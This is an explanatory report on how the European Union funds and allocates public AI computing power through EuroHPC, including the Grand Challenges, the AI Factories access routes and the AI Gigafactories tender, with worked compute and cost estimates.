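# The European Union's AI Factories and AI Gigafactories: how public computing power is allocated

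## Free supercomputer time for AI startups and the Large AI Grand Challenge

The European Union funds computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and allocates it to companies, researchers and public bodies through three programmes. The first, which began in 2023, gives AI startups free time on public supercomputers. The second has built a network of AI Factories around those machines, with staff who help users run their projects. The third, part of the InvestAI initiative of February 2025, is meant to produce AI Gigafactories, much larger sites led by industry. Its tender is still running in December 2026.

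All three programmes provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The usual unit is the GPU hour, which is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the chip on which developers train most AI models. A company that uses 100 of these chips for a full day uses 2,400 GPU hours. A public body that gives compute away must decide who may apply, how to choose among applicants, and what to ask of them in return. The EU took its first rules from a system it had designed for scientists.

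### Who pays for the machines, and who used them first

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) owns all or part of each machine. EuroHPC is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with its Participating States, the countries that have joined it and share the cost. The EU's governments created it in 2018 and renewed its mandate in 2021 with *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which committed up to €3.08 billion of EU money on condition that the Participating States at least matched it.

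The EU budget covers up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs of a high-end machine, or up to 35% for a mid-range one. The host country or countries pay the rest. The EU and the host countries share access time in proportion to their funding, so if the EU has paid half the cost, EuroHPC allocates half of the running time and the host countries allocate the other half.

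EuroHPC holds half of the computing time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and ten countries divide the other half based on what each contributed, according to LUMI's *FAQ*. A company headquartered in one of those countries can apply for time from both its own country's share and EuroHPC's. A Latvian company can apply only for EuroHPC's share because Latvia is not one of the ten.

EuroHPC was set up to put science first. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)8* (2018), the proposal behind the original EuroHPC, opened the machines to public and private users "primarily for research and innovation purposes", and the 2021 regulation kept that priority. LUMI's operators expected its main uses to include climate modelling and genome analysis. *LEONARDO* (2023), a technical description of EuroHPC's machine in Bologna, presents it as a research facility with an expected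 life of five years. EuroHPC allocated computing time through scientific peer review. Public-sector users paid nothing, while commercial users paid market prices and could use no more than 20% of the EU's share.

The 2021 regulation already allowed small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) free supercomputer time for "private innovation activities", where appropriate, and exempted them from the open-science duty that applied to other users. But the application process was designed for scientific projects and did not suit them.

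### From a speech to a new legal mandate

In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI startups. The Commission and EuroHPC followed with a joint commitment on 16 November (reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2023). They launched a prize competition the same day, promised access for "ethical and responsible" startups more generally, and said the Commission would propose changes to EuroHPC's founding regulation.

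The European Commission made the proposal on 24 January 2024 as part of a wider package, described in its *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024). The package also created the AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI Act, and included funding for generative AI. Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’* (2024) reported that there was no new money for the supercomputers and that EuroHPC would redeploy funds from its other projects. EuroHPC's director, Anders Jensen, thought this was workable because the original budget had been very generous. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance welcomed the plan but considered the budget too small unless it drew in private investment. Holger Hoos, a founder of the research network CLAIRE, argued that the plan would scatter money and computing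 power across the continent when AI research needed them concentrated.

By January 2024, before the law changed, EuroHPC had revised its access policy to give AI projects their own category in peer review, so that reviewers could compare them with each other, and to make it easier for industrial users to apply. These changes applied only to the EU's share of each machine. The head of the Jülich centre, which was to host the JUPITER supercomputer, told Science|Business that Germany might have to change its national rules to let companies use the machine without publishing their results.

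The legal change took effect on 9 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) gave EuroHPC a seventh objective, to develop and operate AI Factories. EuroHPC could now buy machines designed primarily for training large general-purpose models, with the EU again paying up to half, and it had to provide dedicated access for startups and SMEs. The amendment did little to change the price of access, since SMEs could already get time for free.

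The amendment also restricted the AI machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values. Trustworthy AI is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust, but the amendment contains no test for it. In January 2024 a Commission spokesman could say only that EuroHPC ranked requests on quality and pertinence. Jensen hoped the AI Act would spare his organisation from making a political judgement about what the phrase meant.

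### The terms of the Large AI Grand Challenge

The first real trial of the idea was the prize competition of November 2023, which was run by AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI contests, and ended before the new mandate took effect. Under the terms in AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, an applicant had to be a single SME established in an EU member state, with experience of large-scale AI models and a purely civil project. Universities, large companies and consortia could not enter. A firm could submit one proposal for LUMI and another for Leonardo, but it could not win on both.

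Up to four winners would each receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours to use within 12 months. Even at an assumed rental price of €1 per GPU hour, the compute would be worth eight times the cash.

Applications closed on 13 February 2024, and the Commission announced the winners on 26 June, as Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* reported. A panel had picked four of 94 proposals, or about 4%. LUMI listed them:

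- Lingua Custodia, a French firm that builds language software for finance
- Unbabel, a Portuguese company that combines AI with human translators
- Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm working on Balto-Slavic languages
- Textgain, a Belgian startup that analyses text, including hate speech

All four were specialists in language technology. EuroHPC then found additional time on MareNostrum 5, its supercomputer in Barcelona, so AI-BOOST also gave funding and 800,000 hours to the fifth-ranked applicant, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, each of the five had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in return. After the 12 months, each also had to either release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research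 findings.

This was more than the 2021 regulation required of SMEs, but still not much. Because of the "or", a winner could keep its model private and publish a paper instead. A winner that released its model could still forbid commercial use, which would withhold it from other European businesses and fall short of the usual definition of open source.

### What 2 million GPU hours can train

How much computing 2 million GPU hours provides depends on what counts as a GPU. LUMI uses AMD MI250X modules, each with two processor dies. Software treats each die as a separate GPU, but LUMI's *Billing policy* counts one GPU hour as one hour on the full module. If LUMI billed by the die, 2 million GPU hours would provide half as much computing. Users can also lose hours to idle hardware, because LUMI bills jobs on its main GPU partition for whole nodes of four modules, even if they use only one die.

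Leonardo has four Nvidia GPUs per node. *LEONARDO Supercomputer*, a call for proposals from ASC, an Austrian computing centre, measures allocations there in GPU hours. A call from INAF, Italy's astrophysics institute, instead counts core hours, meaning hours on one core of the ordinary processor beside the GPUs. Each node has 32 cores, according to Bocchinfuso (2026) of Leonardo's host CINECA, so one GPU hour corresponds to eight core hours.

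LUMI's *GPU nodes* lists 2,978 nodes, which hold 11,912 modules. The prize of two million GPU hours would occupy all of them for seven days, or all of Leonardo's 13,824 GPUs for six. Spread over a full year, it would keep about 228 GPUs running without a break.

To compare this with the largest models, one has to convert hours into arithmetic operations. Suppose that each GPU performs 100 trillion (10^14) useful operations per second during training. Then:

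2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^14 operations ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

A common marker for the largest models is 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The prize provides about a fourteenth of that, and would provide only about a seventh even at twice the assumed speed.

The prize was enough for what the rules required, though. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). If little goes wrong, 7 × 10^23 operations can therefore train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, which is a substantial training run for a small company.

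### What the winners produced

Tilde followed the terms most closely. Its model, TildeOpen, has about 30 billion parameters, which meets the size requirement. In September 2025 the company released the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download, which meets the stricter form of the release requirement.

Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, changed course. Its main result is a model architecture called Dragon, which it developed on Leonardo and JUPITER. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* states that the design matches leading models with a third of the computing power, but gives no benchmark results, so the figure is best read as a promoter's claim. The first Dragon model has 3.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of the minimum that the Challenge set, and larger versions are to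 follow. An efficient small model may well be more useful to a finance firm than a mediocre large one, but it is not the model that the rules described, and the Commission presented it as a success for the programme.

Unbabel's case shows how hard it is to trace results to the prize. In March 2025, about nine months after the award, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (Martins, 2025), a talk at EuroHPC's annual summit, listed the models that Unbabel and its academic partners had trained on European public machines. The Tower family, which specialises in translation, had won eight of eleven language pairs in the human evaluation of a 2024 translation contest, ahead of GPT-4 and Google Translate. The EuroLLM family, which covers all 24 official EU languages, had more than 300,000 downloads. Unbabel and its partners trained both families on MareNostrum 5 under ordinary EuroHPC grants. Unbabel's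 model from the Challenge, TowerMoE on Leonardo, was still listed as "coming soon".

The EuroLLM grant was for 1.68 million GPU hours, nearly as much as a Grand Challenge prize, so a team with good academic partners could get compute on this scale through the scientific route. The Challenge also offered cash and publicity, and it was open to firms without such partners.

Martins reported no big problems with the machines, but he said that faults in the communication between nodes had delayed large jobs, queues were sometimes long, and short time limits forced frequent restarts. He complained most sharply about peer review, saying that a six-month wait for a grant "kills EU's competitiveness" in a field that moves this fast. The Challenge was only a little quicker, with more than four months between its deadline and its result.

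### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

On 13 February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC launched a successor, again through AI-BOOST, and reversed nearly every term. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) called for one project to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with at least 400 billion parameters. The winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year.

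The first Challenge excluded consortia and large companies. The second was open to both, and CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the conditions. A private company had to lead, and participants had to be under EU control, whereas the earlier rules required only that they be established in a member state. Applicants also needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters, which few European firms have. The winner must comply with the AI Act and publish the model's weights and architecture, and can no longer publish a paper instead.

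The European Commission announced the winner on 19 June 2026, a few weeks late. Its *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, with the German research organisation Fraunhofer as its partner. The consortium plans an open model in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn had the necessary experience, as heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models of 263 and 355 billion parameters. Marchandon, in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, reported that Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi and that the company declined to disclose details of its funding. Foreign backing is compatible with EU control, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how much influence the foreign backers have.

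Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Marchandon that Europe already has what it needs in EuroHPC, because training a frontier model takes far less compute than serving hundreds of millions of users. He may be right about serving users, but that does not settle whether an award of 2.5% is enough for training. On LUMI and Leonardo alone, 2.5% of a year's theoretical maximum is about 5.6 million GPU hours. At the speed assumed above, this gives 2 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times a 2024 prize and a fifth of 10^25. JUPITER and other newer machines would add to that.

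The computing power needed depends heavily on the model's design. The Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 30 October 2026) puts the planned model at about 500 billion parameters. If every parameter processed every token, training on 13 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^25 operations, far beyond the award on this estimate. However, the Commission's call favoured "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only a fraction of the parameters works on each token. With a tenth of them active, training would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is feasible if the newer machines supply a good part of the time.

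As of that report, the model was due in 2027. Domyn trained a smaller model, Domyn Edge, on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens and released it on 20 October 2026. Domyn Edge has 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number the consortium has promised for the larger model.

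## AI Factories: who gets computing time and on what terms

The Grand Challenges gave very large awards to a few winners, while AI Factories are meant for routine use by many companies, including some that have never used a supercomputer.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists what an AI Factory should add to its central supercomputer. The main additions are a data lab, which gives users secure access to industrial and public data; cloud services for running trained models; programming help; and training courses. A "one-stop shop" at each site directs users to these services. The Barcelona factory also runs an accelerator that combines computing time with mentoring. Rojas's *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* (2026) reports that the accelerator moved from a pilot to full operation in October 2026, and that startups can reach some of the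 factory's services through a portal run by the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Nineteen factories and thirteen antennas

EuroHPC chose the sites in three rounds. It announced the first seven on 10 December 2024: Barcelona, Bologna, Kajaani, Linköping, Stuttgart, Athens and Bissen in Luxembourg, according to Akin Gump's *EuroHPC Selects First Sites for AI Factories in Europe*. In March 2025 it added six more, in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia, according to ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites, including one in France*. The last six followed on 10 October 2025, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. That makes 19 factories in 16 countries, since Germany, Poland and Spain have two each.

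On the same day in October, EuroHPC also selected 13 AI Factory Antennas. An antenna is a national support centre that gives users remote access to a partner factory's supercomputer, so its country does not need to buy one. AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) put the EU's contribution at around €55 million, which the Participating States match. There was little competition for the money, as Ideal-ist, an advice network for applicants to EU research programmes, recorded 14 proposals, of which 13 passed the quality threshold.

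Most AI Factories were announced before their new supercomputers were available. In January 2026, according to its list, three factories were to use supercomputers that EuroHPC had already planned, six were offering older machines until their AI systems arrived, and ten were waiting for new ones. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that its board had approved a supplier for LUMI-AI, the new machine in Kajaani, by September 2026. The board did not approve the call for tenders for the machine in Poznań, Poland, until November, 20 months after selecting the site. The French factory's supercomputer, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

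The largest machine in the network is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) lists it as having 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each contains a GPU of the same generation as Nvidia's H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip's performance as a number of H100s. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) reports that in October 2025 EuroHPC's other working machines had 30,324 GPUs, and another 27,104 were about to come into use in JUPITER and two smaller systems. JUPITER accounts for about two-fifths of these 57,428 GPUs.

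### What the €10 billion covers

EuroHPC and the Commission often cite €10 billion in investment. Lemke and Schneider describe it as money already invested in AI factories, but EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) defines it as overall investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027. It therefore includes machines that EuroHPC bought for science before AI Factories existed. The same slides give €2.6 billion "mobilised" for the factories and antennas alone, a word that does not distinguish money spent from money pledged.

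As with earlier EuroHPC machines, the host countries share the cost with the EU. The first seven factories were a €1.5 billion investment, half of it from the EU, according to EUbusiness. The terms below apply only to the EU's share of computing time, since the host countries allocate their own shares.

### Three routes for companies and one for science

EuroHPC published its first call for the factories in April 2025, before most of the new machines existed. Companies can apply through three routes, depending on how much computing time they need, and researchers through a fourth. The allocation sizes below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by the Czech National Competence Centre in high-performance computing (HPC).

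| Route | Size of award | Duration | Selection | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | First come, first served | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | First come, first served | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Expert evaluation | About 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
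| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node hours | 6 or 12 months | Peer review | About 1 month after a cut-off date |

Playground access is for newcomers. A company can send a short application at any time, naming one machine. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), reviewers check only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, and do not compare it with other projects. An award of 5,000 GPU hours runs about seven GPUs continuously for a month, or about two for three months, which is enough to test an idea.

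Fast Lane works the same way but expects some experience with supercomputers. Its maximum of 50,000 GPU hours would run about 23 GPUs for three months, or all of JUPITER for about two hours. At the speed assumed for the Grand Challenge prize, that is 1.8 × 10^22 operations. By the same rule of thumb, this could train a small, 1-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, or fine-tune an existing 70-billion-parameter model (train it further on specialised data) on about 43 billion tokens. Few startups have that much specialised text, so Fast Lane is generous for fine-tuning.

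However, an hour provides more computing on some machines than on others. Leonardo uses Nvidia's A100 chips, which are a generation older than the Hopper chips in MareNostrum 5. On paper, a Hopper chip is about three times as fast for AI training, so a company that can choose its machine should ask for the one with the newer chips.

Companies that need more than 50,000 GPU hours must compete for Large Scale access, which has two application deadlines a month. A panel of experts from EuroHPC's industrial innovation group judges the applications on innovation and impact. An award can be as large as 2.4 million hours, which is enough to run 274 GPUs for a year and exceeds the 2 million hours that each of the four original Grand Challenge winners received as a prize in 2024. The evaluation takes about two weeks, while peer review for the largest scientific awards still takes six months, the wait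 that Martins complained about.

### Who gets time free, and who goes first

As under the 2021 regulation, SMEs pay nothing if they use the time for innovation, and other companies pay commercial rates, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. At the €1 per GPU hour assumed earlier, a full Fast Lane award is worth €50,000 and the largest Large Scale award is worth €2.4 million.

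Applicants must be located in an EU member state or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the countries eligible for the older machines, which include Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Eligibility under these rules depends on a company's location, while the Frontier AI Grand Challenge also required EU control.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives priority to companies that have won a challenge award from the EIC Accelerator, a European Innovation Council funding scheme, and passes their applications without further assessment. This saves time by relying on another EU body's earlier judgement, but it also makes it easier for a company with one EU award to get a second.

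In return, users generally have to acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report when the allocation ends. EuroHPC's general conditions do not require them to release a model or publish their research. A company that receives 2.4 million free hours may therefore have fewer obligations to the public than a Grand Challenge winner had for 2 million.

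In June and October 2025, the industrial routes could use up to 30% of the EU's access time, but companies had no guaranteed minimum. Where the EU has paid half the cost of a machine, 30% of the EU's time is 15% of the machine's total. Where it has paid 35%, the figure is about 10%. If the EU's share of JUPITER is half, the limit is about 31.5 million GPU hours a year, assuming the machine runs continuously. Thirteen of the largest Large Scale awards would use all of it.

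The science route had a separate ceiling of 25%. It is free for universities, research institutes and public authorities, and reviewers assess scientific excellence and the quality of the work plan as well as innovation and impact. Projects that already have EU research funding get priority and skip the review. A large company can also get free time this way if it belongs to a collaborative project under the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe funding programmes. EuroHPC's slides from June 2025 said awards last six months, while those from March 2026 said 12 months.

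The science awards are larger than they look in the table, because EuroHPC counts them in node hours. On a machine with four GPUs per node, such as Leonardo, 90,000 node hours equal 360,000 GPU hours. That is still less than a sixth of the Large Scale maximum. Academic teams that need more can apply through the older, slower scientific routes.

### How much time companies have used

In October 2025 and again in January 2026, EuroHPC reported that it had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 per project. This total combines every access route, including years of climate and physics simulations, and it counts hours awarded, which may differ from hours used. It doesn't show how many startups applied to the factories, how many succeeded or how much time they received. EuroHPC's activity report for 2025, which EuroHPC JU's *Publications*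 dates to June 2026, is the obvious place to look for a breakdown.

EuroHPC also seems to have started late on measuring results. In April 2026, a year after the industrial routes opened, it launched a €25 million call for a project to coordinate the factories and antennas, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026). The project's tasks include identifying and collecting common indicators of the factories' impact, according to the call text reproduced by EU Funding Assistance.

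Better evidence of interest among small companies comes from another scheme, FFplus. This EU project pays SMEs to try supercomputing and expects them to obtain the computing time from EuroHPC or a national centre. Its second call for generative AI studies reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. But the call offered about €4 million in grants, and companies may have wanted the money more than access to a supercomputer.

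### Whether the factories suit commercial users

Lemke and Schneider, of the interface think tank, compared the 13 factories selected before October 2025 by their machines, the organisations in each consortium and the surrounding region's score on the EU's Regional Innovation Scoreboard. They concluded that the factories suit researchers and medium-sized models, but cannot by themselves bring about commercial AI innovation at scale.

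Universities and research institutes dominated the consortia. Eleven of the 13 had at least one such partner, and research institutions alone led the Swedish and Greek factories and one of the Polish ones. Slightly more than half included a private-sector partner or an organisation that supports companies. Only three offered connections to investors or other funders, and one offered money for a proof of concept. Nine covered at least five industrial sectors. Only HammerHAI in Stuttgart concentrated entirely on local strengths, which were engineering and manufacturing.

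Partner lists are only indirect evidence of who uses a factory, because they show who runs it. The study's categories are also rough. It treats the two exceptions, Barcelona and LUMI, as government-led, although the Barcelona Supercomputing Center is itself a research institution. A research centre may serve startups well if it hires the right staff, and Barcelona's accelerator is an attempt to do so.

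The argument based on the access terms is stronger. A cloud customer can rent more GPUs within minutes and keep them for as long as it pays. A factory user gets a fixed number of hours for at most a year and then has to reapply. This suits a company training a prototype, but not one whose product suddenly attracts customers. Lemke and Schneider recommend that the factories help successful users move to commercial clouds.

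The software is a further obstacle. Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues (*AI Factories*, 2025) point out that supercomputer users have to reserve hardware and wait in a queue, sometimes for days, while most AI developers are used to cloud tools that adjust capacity automatically. They propose running both kinds of software on the same machine, with a shared pool of GPUs. EuroHPC has moved in this direction. Wood's plans for the new AI machines include cloud tools, stronger separation between users and support for running finished models, and in November 2026 the board approved a call to develop a common software stack for the factories. But the first users have had to work with the older systems.

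### Whether the factories are in the right places

Kyosovska and Renda (2025), of the Brussels think tank CEPS, studied the same 13 factories in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*. They ranked Europe's regions by AI publications, AI patents and venture capital investment in AI startups, mostly from 2021 to mid-2025, scaling each measure from 0 to 100 and adding the three together. Inner London came first, followed by the Paris region, the Munich area, the Eindhoven region and Stockholm. Only three of the 13 factories were in the top 20 regions: the French one near Paris and the German ones in Stuttgart and Jülich. They also found that the factory regions cooperate little with each other, although the programme presents the factories as a network.

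The count depends on the measure. Lemke and Schneider also found few factories near major AI hubs, but the two they named were Paris and Barcelona. The sites look better on the EU's broader innovation scoreboard, where nine of the 13 are in "leading" or "strong" regions. Both studies still support the view that EuroHPC did not simply place factories where AI talent is. Kyosovska and Renda's explanation is that nine of the 13 factories are on sites that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer.

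EuroHPC also did not consistently choose sites with cheap electricity. Kyosovska and Renda rated countries on electricity prices, renewable generation and carbon intensity, and the Nordic countries scored best. In a separate price comparison, only the factories in Sweden and, to some extent, Finland had electricity prices close to those at selected sites in the United States and China. Kyosovska and Renda criticise the choice of sites on energy grounds in their summary, but in the main text they suggest that the Commission favoured places with efficient infrastructure and call this potentially sensible.

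There is a good case for spreading the sites. Users can work remotely, so a startup in Munich does not need a supercomputer there, and Kyosovska and Renda acknowledge that American companies also build data centres far from their main pools of talent. They add that a wide network gives more Europeans a chance to use the machines. There is also a financial reason, since EuroHPC depends on national governments for about half the money, and a government is more likely to pay for a machine on its own territory.

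To connect its dispersed sites, EuroHPC is spending €20 million on a platform that will give each user one identity across all its machines and help direct jobs to suitable systems. AI Factories are due to join in a release planned for the end of 2026. Better links make it easier to share many small and medium-sized jobs among sites, but they help much less with one very large training run, in which thousands of GPUs must exchange data constantly and so normally need to be in the same place. In a July 2025 document published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission wrote that even a factory with 25,000 advanced chips, the most that EuroHPC planned for any site, can develop only "middle-range" models.

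## InvestAI gigafactories: from sharing construction costs to buying computing time

The Commission wants AI Gigafactories to go beyond those middle-range models. Each site must eventually hold at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, about three times as many as JUPITER. A group of companies will build and run each site. Public bodies originally planned to share construction costs, but they now plan to buy computing time from the finished sites.

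### From a €200 billion announcement to a tender

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris on 11 February 2025, with a headline figure of €200 billion. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of that for AI in Europe through a separate campaign, the EU AI Champions Initiative, and InvestAI was to add €50 billion. InvestAI included €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, with public money covering about a third of the capital cost.

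The Commission then invited companies to register their interest. By June 2025 it had 76 responses proposing 60 sites in 16 member states. The responses were not binding, so they are weak evidence of how many companies would invest.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, of 16 January 2026, gave EuroHPC the legal power to support gigafactories. It limits the EU's contribution to 17% of a site's IT CAPEX, which is the capital cost of the computing equipment, excluding the building and the running costs. Participating States must at least match the EU's contribution. If they pay the same amount, the public share is still about a third (34%), but only of the equipment cost.

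The regulation allowed two forms of support. According to EuroHPC JU's pre-tender guidance, public bodies could either pay for part of the equipment upfront or commit to buying compute access time (a share of the site's running time) over about five years, and bidders were to choose between them. When the tender opened on 30 July 2026, it offered only the purchase of access time. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU announced up to seven sites and said it expected them to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Public funding of up to €10 billion brings the total to the €30 billion that press reports usually cite.

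### How the purchase works

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. Independent experts help EuroHPC rank the bids. A winning consortium signs a framework contract with EuroHPC, which acts for itself and for the governments buying computing time. The consortium then raises the money and builds the site, and it has up to 18 months to start operating. Once the site passes a technical audit, the public bodies pay in instalments for five years, at the prices the consortium set in its bid.

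Governments promise to help pay for whichever site EuroHPC JU selects on their territory, but it gives them no role in the evaluation. This is meant to keep the payments from looking like aid that a government has steered to a favoured company, which could breach the EU's state aid rules.

This arrangement protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens, which matters because EuroHPC estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion. It also helps the consortium, because the public bodies act as an anchor customer, a large buyer whose advance commitment makes a site easier to finance. But the consortium must still raise all the money for construction, since public payments start only once the site is running.

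Fixing prices in advance carries a risk for both sides. If computing becomes much cheaper over the five years, public bodies will pay more than the market price, and if chips become scarce, they will pay less. The price per unit of performance in later contracts cannot exceed the price in the original bid, but it does not have to be lower.

### Two sizes of site and two phases

The tender has two lots, one for medium sites and one for large. In both, the consortium builds the site in two phases. The chip counts below are in H100-equivalents.

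| | Lot 1: four medium sites | Lot 2: three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per site, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payment per site, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

Only Phase 1 has firm EU funding. Its four payments of €100 million and three of €200 million total €1 billion, which is available in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, noted the gap between the €30 billion headline figure and the roughly €1 billion committed.

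If Phase 2 is never funded, the EU may end up with sites that do not meet its own definition of a gigafactory. A medium site with 25,000 H100-equivalents would be about the size of JUPITER. Bids must include a binding roadmap to full size, but the 12-month deadline for the expansion starts only when the additional funds are available, so a consortium apparently does not have to expand at its own expense.

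The unit of measurement also makes the target easier to reach. In February 2025 the Commission described sites with about 100,000 chips of the latest generation. The tender instead measures size in H100-equivalents, and the H100 dates from 2022. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so 50,000 of them would meet the final minimum for a large site. A consortium may build more, but the EU will pay no more than the ceiling for that lot.

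### What the public money buys

A large site can receive the full €200 million in Phase 1 only if its IT CAPEX is at least €1.18 billion (€200 million divided by 0.17). That is about €29,400 per H100-equivalent for a site with the minimum of 40,000. If the equipment cost €20,000 per H100-equivalent, that site's IT CAPEX would be €800 million and the EU could pay no more than €136 million.

The cap matters even more over both phases. To receive the maximum of €1 billion from the EU, a large site would need IT CAPEX of about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate for an entire site, including the building. The EU may therefore contribute less than the €5 billion maximum for the programme, even if the next budget provides the money.

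How much time the payments buy depends on prices that bidders have yet to offer. Suppose that one hour on an H100-equivalent costs €2. That is twice the price assumed for the Grand Challenge prize, because the chips are newer and the price includes software and support. With exact matching, the public bodies have €400 million to spend on a large site in Phase 1:

€400 million ÷ €2 = 200 million GPU hours

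40,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 5 years ≈ 1.75 billion GPU hours

The public share is then about 11% of the site's time. It would be about 23% at €1 an hour and 6% at €4.

On EuroHPC's own supercomputers, a funder's share of the time equals its share of the cost. In the gigafactory purchase, a sum equal to 34% of the equipment cost buys 11% of the time. For that sum to buy 34%, the price would have to be €0.67 an hour, which would cover the equipment but not the building, electricity, staff, interest or profit. The public pays for most of these separately on EuroHPC's machines, so comparing the two percentages makes the purchase look worse than it is.

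The EU's firm commitment of €1 billion buys a modest amount of computing. At €2 an hour, it pays for 100 million GPU hours a year across all seven sites. If the EU holds half of JUPITER, it already has about 105 million hours a year on that one machine. If governments matched this money, the gigafactory hours would double.

An 11% share of a large site also equals about 4,600 chips running all year, but a developer training a very large model wants many more at once for a few weeks or months. Under the tender, consortia are to provide computing time in a single block for such jobs, but only "on a best-efforts basis". A consortium with paying customers on the same chips may be slow to free them.

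### Training, tools and ready-made services

EuroHPC wants to buy more than bare GPU hours, and it divides the services into three layers. Layer 1 gives expert users managed access to the hardware so they can install their own software. Layer 2 adds a development platform with the usual programming tools already set up. Layer 3 offers finished AI services, such as a hosted language model or a translation tool, to public administrations and SMEs that have no AI developers.

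In the first contracts, half of the time bought from a medium site goes to Layer 3 and half to the other two layers. For a large site, 40% goes to Layer 3 and 60% to the other two. Of the 200 million GPU hours in the example, 80 million would therefore go to running finished services. This differs from the Grand Challenges, which existed to train new models, and may suit products in daily use better than the AI Factories' fixed allocations do.

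The buyers will decide who uses the computing time. Each government allocates the time it has bought, according to EuroHPC JU, and a government without a site of its own can buy time at a site in another country. EuroHPC promised in its launch announcement that public and private users would have access, "with a particular focus on start-ups, scale-ups and SMEs". Other customers can buy time directly from the consortium on commercial terms.

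### Moving deadlines and possible bidders

Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC had received no bids. This did not show that companies were uninterested, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and large bids often arrive at the last moment.

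National budgets were a more serious problem. The regulation requires governments to commit their money before the call opens, although EuroHPC's guidance allowed provisional commitments. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. For technical reasons, it also cancelled every draft and submitted bid, so bidders had to enter them again.

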